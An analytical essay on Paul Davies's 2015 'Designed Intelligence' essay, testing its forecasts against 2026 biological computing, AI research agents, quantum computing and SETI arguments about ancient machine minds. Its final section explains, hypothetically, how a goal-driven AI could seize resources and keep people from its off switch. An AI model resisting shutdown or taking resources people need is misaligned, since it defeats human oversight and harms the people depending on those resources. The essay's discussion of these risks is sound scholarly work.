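# Paul Davies's "Designed Intelligence": the 2015 argument that engineered minds will supersede biological ones

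## What does Davies's essay claim, and which of its forecasts can be checked?

Paul Davies is an English physicist and astrobiologist who directs the BEYOND Center for Fundamental Concepts in Science at Arizona State University. He has written more than 20 books, including *The Eerie Silence* (2010), on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). When it was published, he also chaired the SETI Post-Detection Taskgroup, which considers what people should do if the search finds something.

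In January 2015 Davies was among nearly 200 contributors who answered the annual question from Edge.org, an online forum for scientists and writers: "What do you think about machines that think?" *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a selection of the answers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens with the editors' prompt. In it, the editors referred to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence" and to Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race." They then asked what the machines might want, including civil rights.

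### The essay in its own order

*"Designed Intelligence"* (2015) is about 500 words long and begins with vocabulary. Davies complains that discussions of AI have "a distinctly 1950s feel" and attributes much of this to the word "artificial". In everyday speech, he says, it means the opposite of "natural", so people think of robots and digital computers. He finds the idea of a metal contraption having rights or disobeying human laws absurd. He proposes the term Designed Intelligence, or DI, instead.

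The new name comes with a forecast. "Very soon", Davies writes, the distinction between artificial and natural will melt away, because engineers will grow neural circuitry from genetically modified cells and the circuits will assemble themselves into networks of functional modules. Humans will do the designing at first. Smarter DI systems will then take the job over, again "very soon", and set off a runaway growth in complexity. (The mathematician I. J. Good had described much the same process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".)

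Davies thinks DI systems will also have direct and comprehensive links to one another, which will abolish the concept of individual selves. He considers it "just" possible that some of the living circuitry will exploit quantum effects. Such minds would be so remote from human thinking that almost all the traditional questions about the dangers and opportunities of AI would no longer apply.

Only then does he turn to people. Nothing but ethical barriers, in his view, stands in the way of using similar technology on human brains, and he calls the product augmented human intelligence, or AHI. He sees three possible futures:

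1. Humans decline enhancement on ethical grounds and consent to give up their dominant position, ranking below DI from then on.
2. Humans modify their brains and bodies with the same technology, then hand the management of enhancement over to DI. They become superhuman of a sort and exist alongside DI, but remain inferior to it.
3. DI and AHI merge at some point.

People do not stay in charge in any of these futures. Davies gives no argument for leaving that possibility out. He says each future has its own ethical challenges but does not name them.

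In the essay's last sentence, Davies writes that if we are not alone, we should expect to deal with a DI many millions of years old, with an "incomprehensible agenda", rather than with flesh-and-blood aliens. He had argued for old, post-biological minds at length in *The Eerie Silence*, but here he asserts the idea without argument.

Davies gives no dates. The closest he comes to a deadline is "very soon," so checking his forecasts means asking which way things have moved since 2015 and how far.

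### What "designed" covers

The designed intelligence Davies describes is partly living tissue. His designed minds are "post-biological" only in the sense that natural selection did not produce them. Martin Rees, by contrast, expected inorganic minds to take over, and the neuroscientist Kate Jeffery, another contributor to the 2015 collection, wrote of "thinking-beings made from metal and plastic".

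The physicist Frank Wilczek, whose word "quintelligence" Davies borrows for the quantum case, made the same distinction between natural and artificial intelligence. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, Wilczek (2015) argued that if mind emerges from matter, as Francis Crick hypothesised, then all intelligence is machine intelligence, and natural intelligence differs from artificial only in "how it is made". He acknowledged that "only" covers large differences, since brains run huge numbers of noisy cells in parallel while most computers run far faster digital units in series. But Wilczek kept a worry that Davies hoped to leave behind. Following David Hume, he wrote that incentives drive behaviour, and he found military AI the most alarming. Its builders would want it to be alert to threats and good at fighting, and those traits could become paranoia and aggression if they went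 even slightly wrong.

Davies's definition also partly answers a common objection. Arikha (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, argued that human thinking depends on a body, with its hormones and emotions, and that machines lack the "complex, evolved set of biological tissues" this requires. DI has tissue, but a sheet of cultured neurons has no hormones or limbs, so Arikha could still reasonably object.

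The word "designed" is more problematic. Developers of a large AI model choose an architecture, data and a training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves as intended. Nobody designs its abilities the way an engineer designs a bridge. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, whose Edge answer MIRI excerpts, made a related point in 2015: programmers understand each step but still cannot see in the program why the machine behaves as it does. Davies's self-assembling circuits would be similar, because someone would design only the conditions in which they grow. So DI means intelligence that somebody set out to create, which is a weaker idea than the name suggests.

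### Living neurons

Davies's forecast about materials is the easiest to check, and so far it has failed. The leading AI systems of 2026 run on electronic chips in digital computers, which he thought the word "artificial" wrongly brought to mind.

One company, Cortical Labs in Melbourne, does sell computers that use living neurons. It grows the neurons directly on custom silicon chips, so the machines are hybrids. Its researchers became known in 2022 for teaching a culture of 800,000 neurons to play the video game Pong. Their first commercial machine, the CL1, costs $35,000 and can run Doom (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026). In August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school showed visitors a rack of 20 CL1s, with neurons that its scientists derive from stem cells (NUS Medicine, 2026).

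Sources disagree on how many neurons the Singapore rack holds. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 per unit, or 4 million in total, and mentions a further 120 units at work in Melbourne. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million, or 800,000 per unit, the same figure as for the old Pong culture. Even on the higher count, the rack has roughly one five-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain, which has about 86 billion.

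The case for the technology rests on its low electricity use. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's figures of about 25 watts per unit and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack, whereas a dense rack of AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts. But comparing racks means little without knowing how much work each one does, and the partners' announcement contained no energy figures. A CL1 also uses more power than a human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts, but supports less than a hundred-thousandth as many neurons.

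*Biological Reservoir Computing Using Modular Human iPSC-Derived Neuronal Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports one of the few results that can be compared with ordinary machine learning. In reservoir computing, researchers feed a pattern into a complicated system, here a culture of neurons on a CL1, and train a simple program to get the answer from the activity that follows. On MNIST, a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, cultures that combined hippocampal and cortical cells in modules scored up to 88%. A linear classifier, about the simplest program one can train, got the same score in 1998. Unstructured layers of cells did significantly worse than the modular cultures, as did organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

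The modular cultures' results may partly support Davies, who predicted that functional modules would matter. But he also predicted that the modules would form spontaneously, and the organoids, which come closest to organising themselves, performed worse than the modular cultures. Organoid research is still at a stage where learning of any kind is newsworthy. For example, *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) cites "Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids", a paper by Robbins and colleagues published in *Cell Reports* the same year.

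Even the people selling biological computing do not present it as the successor to silicon. Hon Weng Chong, who founded Cortical Labs, told NUS Medicine that it "supplements AI in areas where data is sparse". Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) put it years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology. Davies may still be right about the twenty-second century, but he wrote "very soon", and eleven years later living machines are only a small part of computing.

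### AI that designs AI

The forecast that DI systems will replace their human designers has done much better, if on the wrong hardware.

Another of the Edge answers that MIRI collected, by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, is a useful yardstick. Dietterich argued that an intelligence explosion requires a system to repeat four steps: run experiments, use them to find new structures that make hard reasoning tractable, design and build new computing mechanisms and algorithms, and give its creations enough autonomy and resources to repeat the steps themselves. He knew of no system that had done this, and he thought that only the fourth step was dangerous.

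AI now does much of the work in the first three. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the average success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

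METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the same trend by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

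This falls short of what Davies described, because DI has not replaced its designers. OpenAI's percentages cover only the tasks that its researchers chose to hand over, and researchers presumably hand over what they expect to go well. Uneven progress also limits the speedup. If agents finished half of a project instantly and people had to do the other half at the old pace, the project would go only twice as fast, which is far from a runaway. People also still largely control Dietterich's fourth step, deciding what to train next and how much computing power to use. But success rates have doubled in seven months, so it would be risky to assume that the designers will keep their jobs for another eleven years.

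### Merged selves

Davies observes that human brains are "only loosely coupled via communication channels". People can talk and write to each other, but they can't think with each other's neurons. Designed intelligence (DI) would not have this limit, and he infers that it would not have separate selves either.

The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin reached nearly the same conclusion in their Edge answer, and they added a step that Davies skips, which is that one computer can read everything in another. They asked whether two PCs would still be two if a permanent connection made all the information on each available to both. They granted that a machine could keep track of where information came from, and so still tell "me" from the others, but they thought the distinction would hardly matter any more.

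Today's teams of AI agents are a partial test. Agents that run on the same model share its weights, the numbers set in training, so they start with more knowledge and habits in common than any two people have. But each agent has its own context (the text it has read and written so far), and it ordinarily learns what another agent is doing only when that agent sends a message or saves a file that both can open. The agents are therefore loosely coupled through communication channels, as Davies said humans are, and a team of them resembles a group of very similar individuals more than a single mind.

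Software could couple agents more tightly, since a program can copy a model's internal state into another instance of that model. But separate contexts let many agents work at once without overloading each other with detail, and an agent checks another's work better if it has not absorbed the same mistakes.

Computers built from living neurons have got about as far. In October 2026 Cortical Labs connected 15 CL1s in a system called HIVE. The units divided tasks between them and completed tests more accurately and efficiently, according to *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026). "Hive mind" seems generous, because dividing up a task is teamwork between separate parties.

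### Quintelligence and quantum AI

Davies credits "quintelligence" to Wilczek but gives no reference. The idea recurs throughout Wilczek's work of the period, but the word is hard to find there. In *Homesteading in Hilbert Space*, Wilczek (2009) expected quantum theory to yield better chips and materials, with which humans, their machines or their "hybrid descendants" would build better minds "in an ascending spiral". His lecture *Quanta, Symmetry, and Topology* (2010) ended with the prospect of "quantum minds". *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), which dates from March 2015, two months after the Edge essays, discusses the subject but uses the term "quantum intelligence". Wilczek's own Edge answer does not mention quantum minds.

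Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) attributes "quintelligence" to Wilczek, but the blogger remembers reading the word in one of Davies's books and cannot say which. The most likely one is *The Eerie Silence*, where Davies suggested, according to Science News' *Book Review*, that some alien intelligence might be a quantum computer in the coldest parts of the galaxy. The post therefore gives no source for the attribution other than Davies. Wilczek may well have coined the word in a talk or conversation, but where he first used it remains unclear.

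An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a weighted combination of both, called a superposition. In *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*, the popular version of his paper, Wilczek imagined a quantum mind that experiences contradictory states together, or sends different parts of itself to explore different scenarios in parallel. Because quantum computation is reversible, he added, the mind could also revisit its past at will. But running a reversible computation backwards restores the earlier state, including memories, so the mind wouldn't know it had gone back unless it had kept a separate record.

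Davies has since returned to the theme with fewer hedges. His book *Quantum 2.0* came out in Britain in November 2025 and worldwide in February 2026. In University of Chicago Press's *Five Questions with Paul Davies, author of "Quantum 2.0"*, he speaks of "the quantum AI that will soon be upon us". In a Gizmodo interview, *From Quantum Spam to Quantum Minds* (Lee, 2026), he says that a quantum AI would see all possible realities at once and would be "a truly alien supermind". His more cautious 2015 phrase, "possible (just)", referred to quantum effects in living circuitry. In the interview he calls himself "a little bit skeptical" about quantum information processing in living organisms, and he is excited instead about AI on quantum computers. He thinks coupling a human brain to a quantum computer is still quite a long way off.

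Quantum computing gives only limited support to the picture of a mind that takes in every possibility. Describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each string of zeros and ones, and for 300 qubits that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But measuring the qubits gives only one string, and Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that *n* qubits cannot on their own deliver more than *n* ordinary bits of information. A quantum algorithm makes the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, which requires a problem with the right structure. A quantum computer can speed up a blind search through *N* possibilities, but it still needs at least on the order of √*N* steps, or about a thousand for a million possibilities.

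Davies could reply that these limits apply only to what outsiders can extract, and that the mind itself might experience the whole superposition. Even if it did, it could never tell anyone about more than a small part of the experience, so it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim.

Quantum hardware is also far from being able to run a mind. In December 2024, Google's researchers reported using 101 physical qubits to store one error-corrected qubit, with the error rate falling by about half at each step up in the size of the error-correcting code. The result was important because long quantum computations depend on that kind of scaling, but it only concerned the storage of a single qubit.

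Wilczek (2019), in *Ecology of Intelligence*, called it "misguided" to wait for quantum computing to bring about a singularity. He thought a singularity of that kind was decades away, if not centuries. He also said that AI had no immediate prospect of surpassing human intelligence, because the engineering was not ready. Progress since then has made that last judgement look wrong, but it has come on electronic chips, so his point about quantum computing still stands.

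## Why would the oldest minds in the universe be designed, and how could we find them?

*The Eerie Silence* gives the reasons behind Davies's closing sentence about aliens. In a passage that Goodreads' *The Eerie Silence Quotes* reproduces, he says it is very likely, or even inevitable, that biological intelligence is "only a transitory phenomenon". He therefore expects any extraterrestrial intelligence we encounter to be post-biological. Martin Rees agrees, and cites Davies in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*.

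The historian of science Steven J. Dick developed the argument more fully. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) proposed that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence has moved beyond biology. He listed Davies's 1995 book *Are We Alone?* among the works that had already raised the idea, but thought nobody had carried it to its logical conclusion.

### The argument from age

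Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. If other technological civilisations exist, most are far older than ours.
2. A civilisation that invents radio builds designed minds soon afterwards.
3. Designed minds outlast their makers or displace them.
4. So a civilisation we happen to meet is probably a designed one.

Dick estimates that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago and allows five billion years for intelligence to evolve, about as long as it took on Earth. The first intelligence in the universe could then have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four to five billion years ago. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, cite an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 6.4 billion years old, almost two billion years older than Earth.

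These dates show how much of a head start other civilisations could have had, but those civilisations would also have had to last. Dick admits that we know almost nothing about how long civilisations last. He gives a range from 100 years, the most that humanity's own record with radio supports, to billions of years.

The second step relies on Earth's example. In September 2015, eight months after the Edge essays appeared, Davies and Rees chaired a symposium that covered post-biological intelligence. Introducing the papers in the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*, the astronomer Seth Shostak wrote that humans will probably build machines with general intelligence within a century or two of developing radio. He assumed that other technological societies would do something similar. Progress in AI since then makes his estimate seem likely to hold, at least for Earth.

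Dick supports the third step with his Intelligence Principle. It holds that cultures change mainly because societies try to preserve and extend their knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." Competition drives this, because a society that declines to improve its intelligence risks losing to one that improves its own. Dick derives a rough timetable from the principle, in which technological civilisations are biological for their first century, may be hybrids of machine and organism until about year 1,000, and are postbiological after that.

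Dick concedes that social scientists have no accepted theory of cultural evolution, so the principle is an extrapolation from human history. It also depends on rivalry, since the inhabitants of a planet with a single government might feel no pressure to build their own successors. Even if the principle is true, it shows only that designed minds will exist, and it takes a further argument to show that biological ones will disappear.

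### A worked example

Suppose every technological civilisation is biological for its first 200 years, and those that survive this phase then have a designed phase lasting until year 1,000,000. A civilisation-year is one civilisation existing for one year. If new civilisations appear at a steady rate, the biological share of civilisation-years equals the share of civilisations that are biological at any moment.

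| Civilisations that survive past year 200 | Biological share of civilisation-years |
|---|---|
| All | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | About 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 67% |

In general, if the biological phase lasts *B* years, the designed phase lasts *D* years and a fraction *s* of civilisations survive to reach it, the biological share is *B* / (*B* + *sD*). The two kinds are equally common when *s* equals *B*/*D*, which here is about 1 in 5,000. If the designed phase lasts a billion years instead, that fraction drops to about 1 in 5 million. So designed minds can outnumber biological ones even if few civilisations survive to produce them, provided those few last long enough.

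Dick estimates that only one civilisation in a million is biological. He divides a thousand years by a billion, which corresponds to the top row of the table, where everybody survives. *SETI in 2020* (Wright, 2021) reports that De Visscher also concluded that artificial intelligences should outnumber biological ones in the galaxy. De Visscher started from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life and so on) and by the average lifetime of a civilisation.

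Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, suggested in The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* that AI might be the "great filter", a threshold so hard to cross that it stops most life from becoming a space-faring civilisation. This would weaken Davies's argument only if the disaster destroyed the machines too. If AI destroys its makers and keeps running, the share of surviving intelligences that are designed goes up.

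The 0.02% estimate for the biological share assumes that every surviving civilisation builds designed minds. If all civilisations survive but 10% refuse to build them and stay biological for the full million years, the share rises to about 10%, so the answer depends almost entirely on how many refuse. The best reply is that these civilisations would have to keep refusing for the whole period, because the transition only has to happen once. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in each year, half will have done so within 7,000 years.

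A diagram in Garrett (2021), in *Expanding World Views*, allows that biological intelligence may always be coupled with machine intelligence rather than replaced by it. Davies's 2015 essay also leaves room for coexistence. In two of his three futures, humans survive as inferiors of designed intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with his calling biological intelligence transitory. Coexistence weakens his claim about contact less, because in a civilisation with both kinds of mind, the smarter kind probably runs the transmitters.

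Replacement may not require machines. At the 2015 symposium, the chemist Steven Benner argued that any species able to reach us would probably have learned to edit its own inherited DNA, and so have escaped Darwinian evolution. Dick would not count such a species as postbiological, because he uses the word to mean artificial intelligence. Davies could probably count it as designed intelligence, because his definition depends on design and allows living tissue. His conclusion is therefore easier to reach than Dick's, but less specific about what we would meet.

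### Whether anyone is there

The table gives shares of a total that may be zero. Davies is unusually firm about this for someone who has worked so closely with SETI. In *Paul Davies*, an interview with Cooper (2009), he called the Drake equation "completely meaningless" because nobody knows the probability that life will emerge on an Earth-like planet, which could be anywhere from close to zero to close to one. Robin Hanson's review of *The Eerie Silence*, Overcoming Bias' *Eerie Errors*, highlights Davies's related observation that belief in extraterrestrial life has become widespread among scientists although the relevant science has barely changed. In the book, Davies guesses that we are probably the only intelligent beings in the observable universe.

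The argument about old designed minds is conditional, and Davies doubts that the condition holds, but he suggests a way to find out more. If biologists discovered a "shadow biosphere", microbes on Earth that descend from a separate origin of life, then life would have started twice on one planet and would presumably be common elsewhere.

The other numbers, five billion years for intelligence to evolve and a short gap between radio and AI, also come from Earth alone. Earth has not yet completed the transition from biological to engineered minds that the argument treats as normal.

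### Older, but how much older?

In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) tried to make the first step of the argument rigorous. They assume that civilisations' lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, so short-lived civilisations are the most numerous. But a civilisation that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist when we look. In this model, the civilisations we detect are on average twice as old as those in the whole population.

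The mean lifetime of civilisations, τ, is unknown. Kipping and colleagues' only evidence about it is that our own civilisation has survived to its present age. They combine this with a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each value of τ is before any evidence, and they have to set a maximum for τ. If that maximum is more than about 2.7 times our own age, the first civilisation we detect will more likely than not be older than us. This is a very weak requirement, because if we date our civilisation from the start of radio, about a century ago, a maximum of about 270 years is enough.

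A civilisation older than ours could still be far younger than Davies's DI, which would be millions of years old. For a detected civilisation to be more likely than not over a million years old, the same formula needs a ceiling of about 8 million years. The result is also very sensitive to the prior. Kipping and colleagues make it proportional to 1/√τ, which favours long lifetimes. A common alternative, 1/τ, gives each order of magnitude equal weight, so a mean lifetime between 100 and 1,000 years is as plausible as one between 1 and 10 million. With that prior, the ceiling needed for a detected civilisation to be more likely than not older than ours rises only from 2.7 to 3.3 times our age, but the ceiling needed for one over a million years old rises to about 18 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. The model therefore supports expecting an older civilisation much more strongly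 than an ancient one.

The conclusion could also fail if civilisations become harder to detect as they age. Kipping and colleagues acknowledge that, if this effect is strong enough, first contact would probably be with a less advanced civilisation. They think this is unlikely because hiding takes effort, but Garrett thinks it may be normal for civilisations to become harder to detect.

### A short window

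Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, models a civilisation whose level of technology grows exponentially at a rate α. Our instruments can only pick up technology between some minimum level, *K*min, and some maximum, *K*max. Below the minimum the signals are too weak, and above the maximum the civilisation uses methods we do not know how to look for. The time it spends in the detectable range is

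τ = ln(*K*max / *K*min) / α.

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a million-fold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which makes the logarithm about 14. If technology doubles every 100 years, the window lasts about 2,000 years. Doubling every 25 years shortens it to about 500 years, and doubling every five years to about 100. For a post-biological civilisation that doubles its technology in under nine months, he gets less than 20 years. The million-fold figure is a guess, but a different guess would change these results little because a logarithm changes slowly.

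In the worked example, if every civilisation survives but the designed ones are visible for only 20 years each, about 91% of *detectable* civilisation-years are biological, compared with 0.02% of all civilisation-years. Designed minds could therefore dominate the galaxy, and we would still expect to discover a biological civilisation like ours first. Garrett similarly argues that searches are biased towards slow-growing civilisations.

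Garrett lists several things that could keep the detection window open. Old infrastructure is expensive to replace, a civilisation might leave a beacon running for millennia, and an advanced AI might improve its radio beacons rather than abandon them. The model also works best for communications, because a civilisation can switch off its radio transmitters but can't use large amounts of energy without giving off heat. So he recommends looking for large, persistent effects that don't depend on a particular technology, such as the waste heat of huge structures built to collect starlight.

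### Where a designed mind might be

Davies had arrived at a similar strategy through different reasoning. He told Cooper that he expects no messages aimed at us, because nobody knows we are here. A civilisation 1,000 light years away won't receive our first radio signals for about another 900 years. The builders of a beacon that transmits in many directions don't need to know who is listening, and the beacon could keep transmitting for millions of years after they had vanished. In 2009 he said that nobody had searched for beacons systematically.

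Beyond beacons, he wants scientists to watch for technosignatures, meaning any observable trace of technology, intended as a message or not. He lists possible examples, mostly as illustrations, including square craters, messages in genomes and regions of space with suspiciously few magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole). Since governments won't fund such searches, he suggests going through data that scientists collect for other reasons.

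An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require guessing what a DI wants. Other authors do guess, and they reach different conclusions. Ćirković and Bradbury adopt Dick's Intelligence Principle and combine it with thermodynamics. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so a computer at 10 kelvin can in principle do 30 times as much computation per joule as one at 300 kelvin. They conclude that advanced civilisations will move towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy. They also expect such civilisations to be compact, more like city-states than empires, and hard to see from a distance. Like Davies, they don't assume that a post-biological civilisation gives up living matter.

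They acknowledge the weak point in their argument, the assumption that all advanced civilisations want to process information as efficiently as possible. They also note that quantum computers might escape this limit. Astronomers can at least use their idea to decide where to point a telescope. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) are less helpful, since they suggest that such minds might communicate by quantum entanglement and so be undetectable to us. Entanglement alone can't carry a message, so the senders would still need an ordinary channel that somebody could in principle detect.

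### The missing machines

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone in a galaxy old enough for someone to have crossed it many times. Designed minds make this absence harder to explain because, as *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* points out, it is easier to imagine machines colonising the galaxy quickly than organisms doing so.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. That is roughly the solar energy that falls on a square kilometre of collector in nine hours at Earth's distance from the Sun. At that speed the probe could cross the galaxy's disk in about 10 million years, around a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Once AI can run industry in space on its own, sending such probes takes few resources, and Ivliev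 thinks that at least some civilisations would do it to keep backups of their knowledge and their biology. They would do it quietly, using small probes that are dormant most of the time.

*Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026), Live Science's report on Ivliev's paper, summarises the idea as aliens having outsourced exploration to superintelligent AI. This leaves out Ivliev's main conclusion that old civilisations with this ability probably never arose close enough to reach us. He prefers that explanation because the alternatives require very sparse probes, probes too faint to detect, or restraint by every civilisation, since a single one could fill a region with probes.

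This result is uncomfortable for Davies because, if Ivliev is right, a DI many millions of years old in our part of the galaxy would probably have left something here by now. But Ivliev's argument depends on motives. He says that sending backups is rational when *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *V* is how much the civilisation values surviving and *c* is the cost. The cost may well be tiny, but nobody knows *V* for a mind with an incomprehensible agenda. The astronomer Sergey Popov, whom Ivliev is answering, argued earlier in 2026 that rational AI would see little point in expanding across the galaxy, because the urge to do so comes mainly from prestige and romance.

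### What the searches have found

No search has produced a confirmed technosignature. Wright lists the radio results published in 2020. Researchers at Breakthrough Listen, the largest private SETI programme, found no artificial signals from more than 1,300 stars at frequencies of 1 to 3.5 gigahertz. They also found none at 4 to 8 gigahertz from stars where any inhabitants could see Earth pass in front of the Sun. Another team spent about 100 hours observing the part of the sky that produced the "Wow!" signal, a strong and still unexplained radio burst from 1977, and detected no repeat.

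Searches for waste heat cover far more targets. The G-HAT survey searched infrared data from NASA's WISE satellite for galaxies where a civilisation had turned a large share of the starlight into heat, and found no obvious case. In 2024 astronomers on Project Hephaistos picked out seven stars, from about five million, whose infrared glow might fit a partial shell of collectors. Follow-up work found radio sources close to three of them that are probably dusty background galaxies.

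Hardly anyone has looked for alien objects in the Solar System. Davies and a colleague, Robert Wagner, proposed searching images of the Moon for alien artefacts, and in 2020 a team showed that a neural network could pick out the Apollo 15 landing site without being told what to look for. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) describes similar work on images from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter and notes that much of the Solar System remains unsearched. These searches bear most directly on Ivliev's quiet probes. If careful searches find nothing, he would take it as further evidence that nobody reached the threshold.

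### Could silence refute Davies?

Finding no aliens can't refute the claim that any intelligence we meet will be designed, because that claim only applies if we meet one. Davies did tell Cooper that it "might be odd" to find no signs whatsoever of alien technology, which sounds more like a prediction. But he also thinks we are probably alone, in which case he should expect to find none.

The "incomprehensible agenda" Davies gives a DI removes most of the remaining basis for predicting what we should see. Popov, Ivliev, and Ćirković and Bradbury each give their machines a motive, so each can say roughly what to look for. Without knowing what a DI wants, we can't say whether it would stay at home, send probes or rebuild its galaxy, and every observation fits equally well. Davies also can't use the agenda to explain the silence, because we have no reason to expect a mind with unknown goals to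 hide rather than be conspicuous.

Energy use is the exception, because a mind has to shed heat whatever its goals. The infrared surveys therefore count against one version of the idea, in which ancient DIs are common and tend to use most of their galaxy's light, but they provide little evidence about DIs that are small or use little energy. To refute Davies's conditional claim more directly, astronomers would have to find a technological species that had lasted for millions of years and was still the unmodified product of natural selection.

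## Does the essay answer the fears people have about AI?

Davies deals with the dangers of AI in one sentence, predicting that "almost all the traditional questions" about them "will be transcended" because designed minds will be so unlike ours.

Some questions would probably stop mattering. If DI has no separate selves, there is little point in asking whether a particular robot should have a vote. But most questions about danger concern what will happen to people, which depends on what DI does, however strange its thinking is. In two of Davies's three futures, humans live with a DI that outranks them, so they would have good reason to ask how it will treat them.

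Some other respondents to the same Edge question offered a more specific reason not to worry. They argued that natural selection gave animals Darwinian drives, such as self-preservation and dominance, and that a designed mind need not have them. Davies never mentions Darwinian drives in the essay, though readers could easily take the phrase "Designed Intelligence" to imply this argument.

### Minds that never had to survive

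The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and he thinks the goal must come from elsewhere. In his view, human despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped the brains of one primate species that way. Pinker found it telling that few people who predict an AI disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to rule anyone.

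In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015), the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel argued that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more accurately, to reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. But he conceded that machines "could become self-interested" if they had to compete for electricity or fuel to survive and could alter their own behaviour. He thought this would happen only if people set it in motion.

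Raza (2015), in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, went further than either. He argued that only "a fully Darwinian process of evolution" can give a creature goals that are really its own. He thought engineers would have to supply an AI's values whether they programmed it piece by piece or copied the structure of the brain, and that they could easily stop it from modifying the most basic ones. He left out artificial life, meaning systems that reproduce with variation and undergo selection. Davies's DI comes close to that exception because each generation designs the next.

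The astronomer Martin Rees shares Davies's long view but still raises the ordinary fears about AI. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), he called human thought a primitive precursor of a machine culture that will spread far beyond Earth. He also asked whether robots would stay docile rather than "going rogue", and warned that a powerful computer might have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes".

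Pinker is right that intelligence and goals are separate, but this doesn't help Davies much. Intelligence alone doesn't make a machine care about us, just as it doesn't make one want to dominate us. Designed things can also drift from their purpose without hormones or a struggle for survival. Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, gave the example of governments and corporations, which people designed to serve them and which have "developed goals of their own". Pinker could answer that corporations consist of people, who did evolve, but the language models of 2026 learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human rivalry and fear of death by imitation rather than evolution.

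### Danger without drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in 2008 how a machine could be dangerous without any evolved drives. Nick Bostrom also explained this, most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom starts from the same premise as Pinker, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Suppose a DI wants only to prove theorems. It will prove more of them with more computers and electricity, and none after somebody switches it off. So it has a reason to gather resources and to keep people away from the switch, though it neither fears death nor enjoys power. The same reasoning holds if it wants to cure diseases or map galaxies. Resources and survival are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any final goal. Keeping its final goals unchanged is another instrumental goal, because an agent that comes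 to want something else will stop working for what it wants now.

This argument is a direct problem for Davies because it applies even if nobody knows what a DI ultimately wants. An "incomprehensible agenda" would therefore not protect people. Whatever the agenda is, the DI will use matter and energy to pursue it, including some that people need.

The argument has exceptions. A DI with a small task it can finish today gains little from seizing a power station, and a DI that wants above all to obey people would leave the switch alone. Rees offers another possible exception, that robots would prefer to build in space, where they have more room, but a DI that starts on Earth has to use Earth's resources first. The empty waste-heat surveys also count slightly against Omohundro and Bostrom's claim, because either there are no old minds within range or "almost any goal" is too strong.

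Pinker considered the worry about an AI "commandeering energy" and overriding human safety. He replied that progress in AI is so slow that engineers will have time to add safeguards, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". That was a reasonable prediction in 2015, but it is much weaker now that AI agents do a growing share of AI research.

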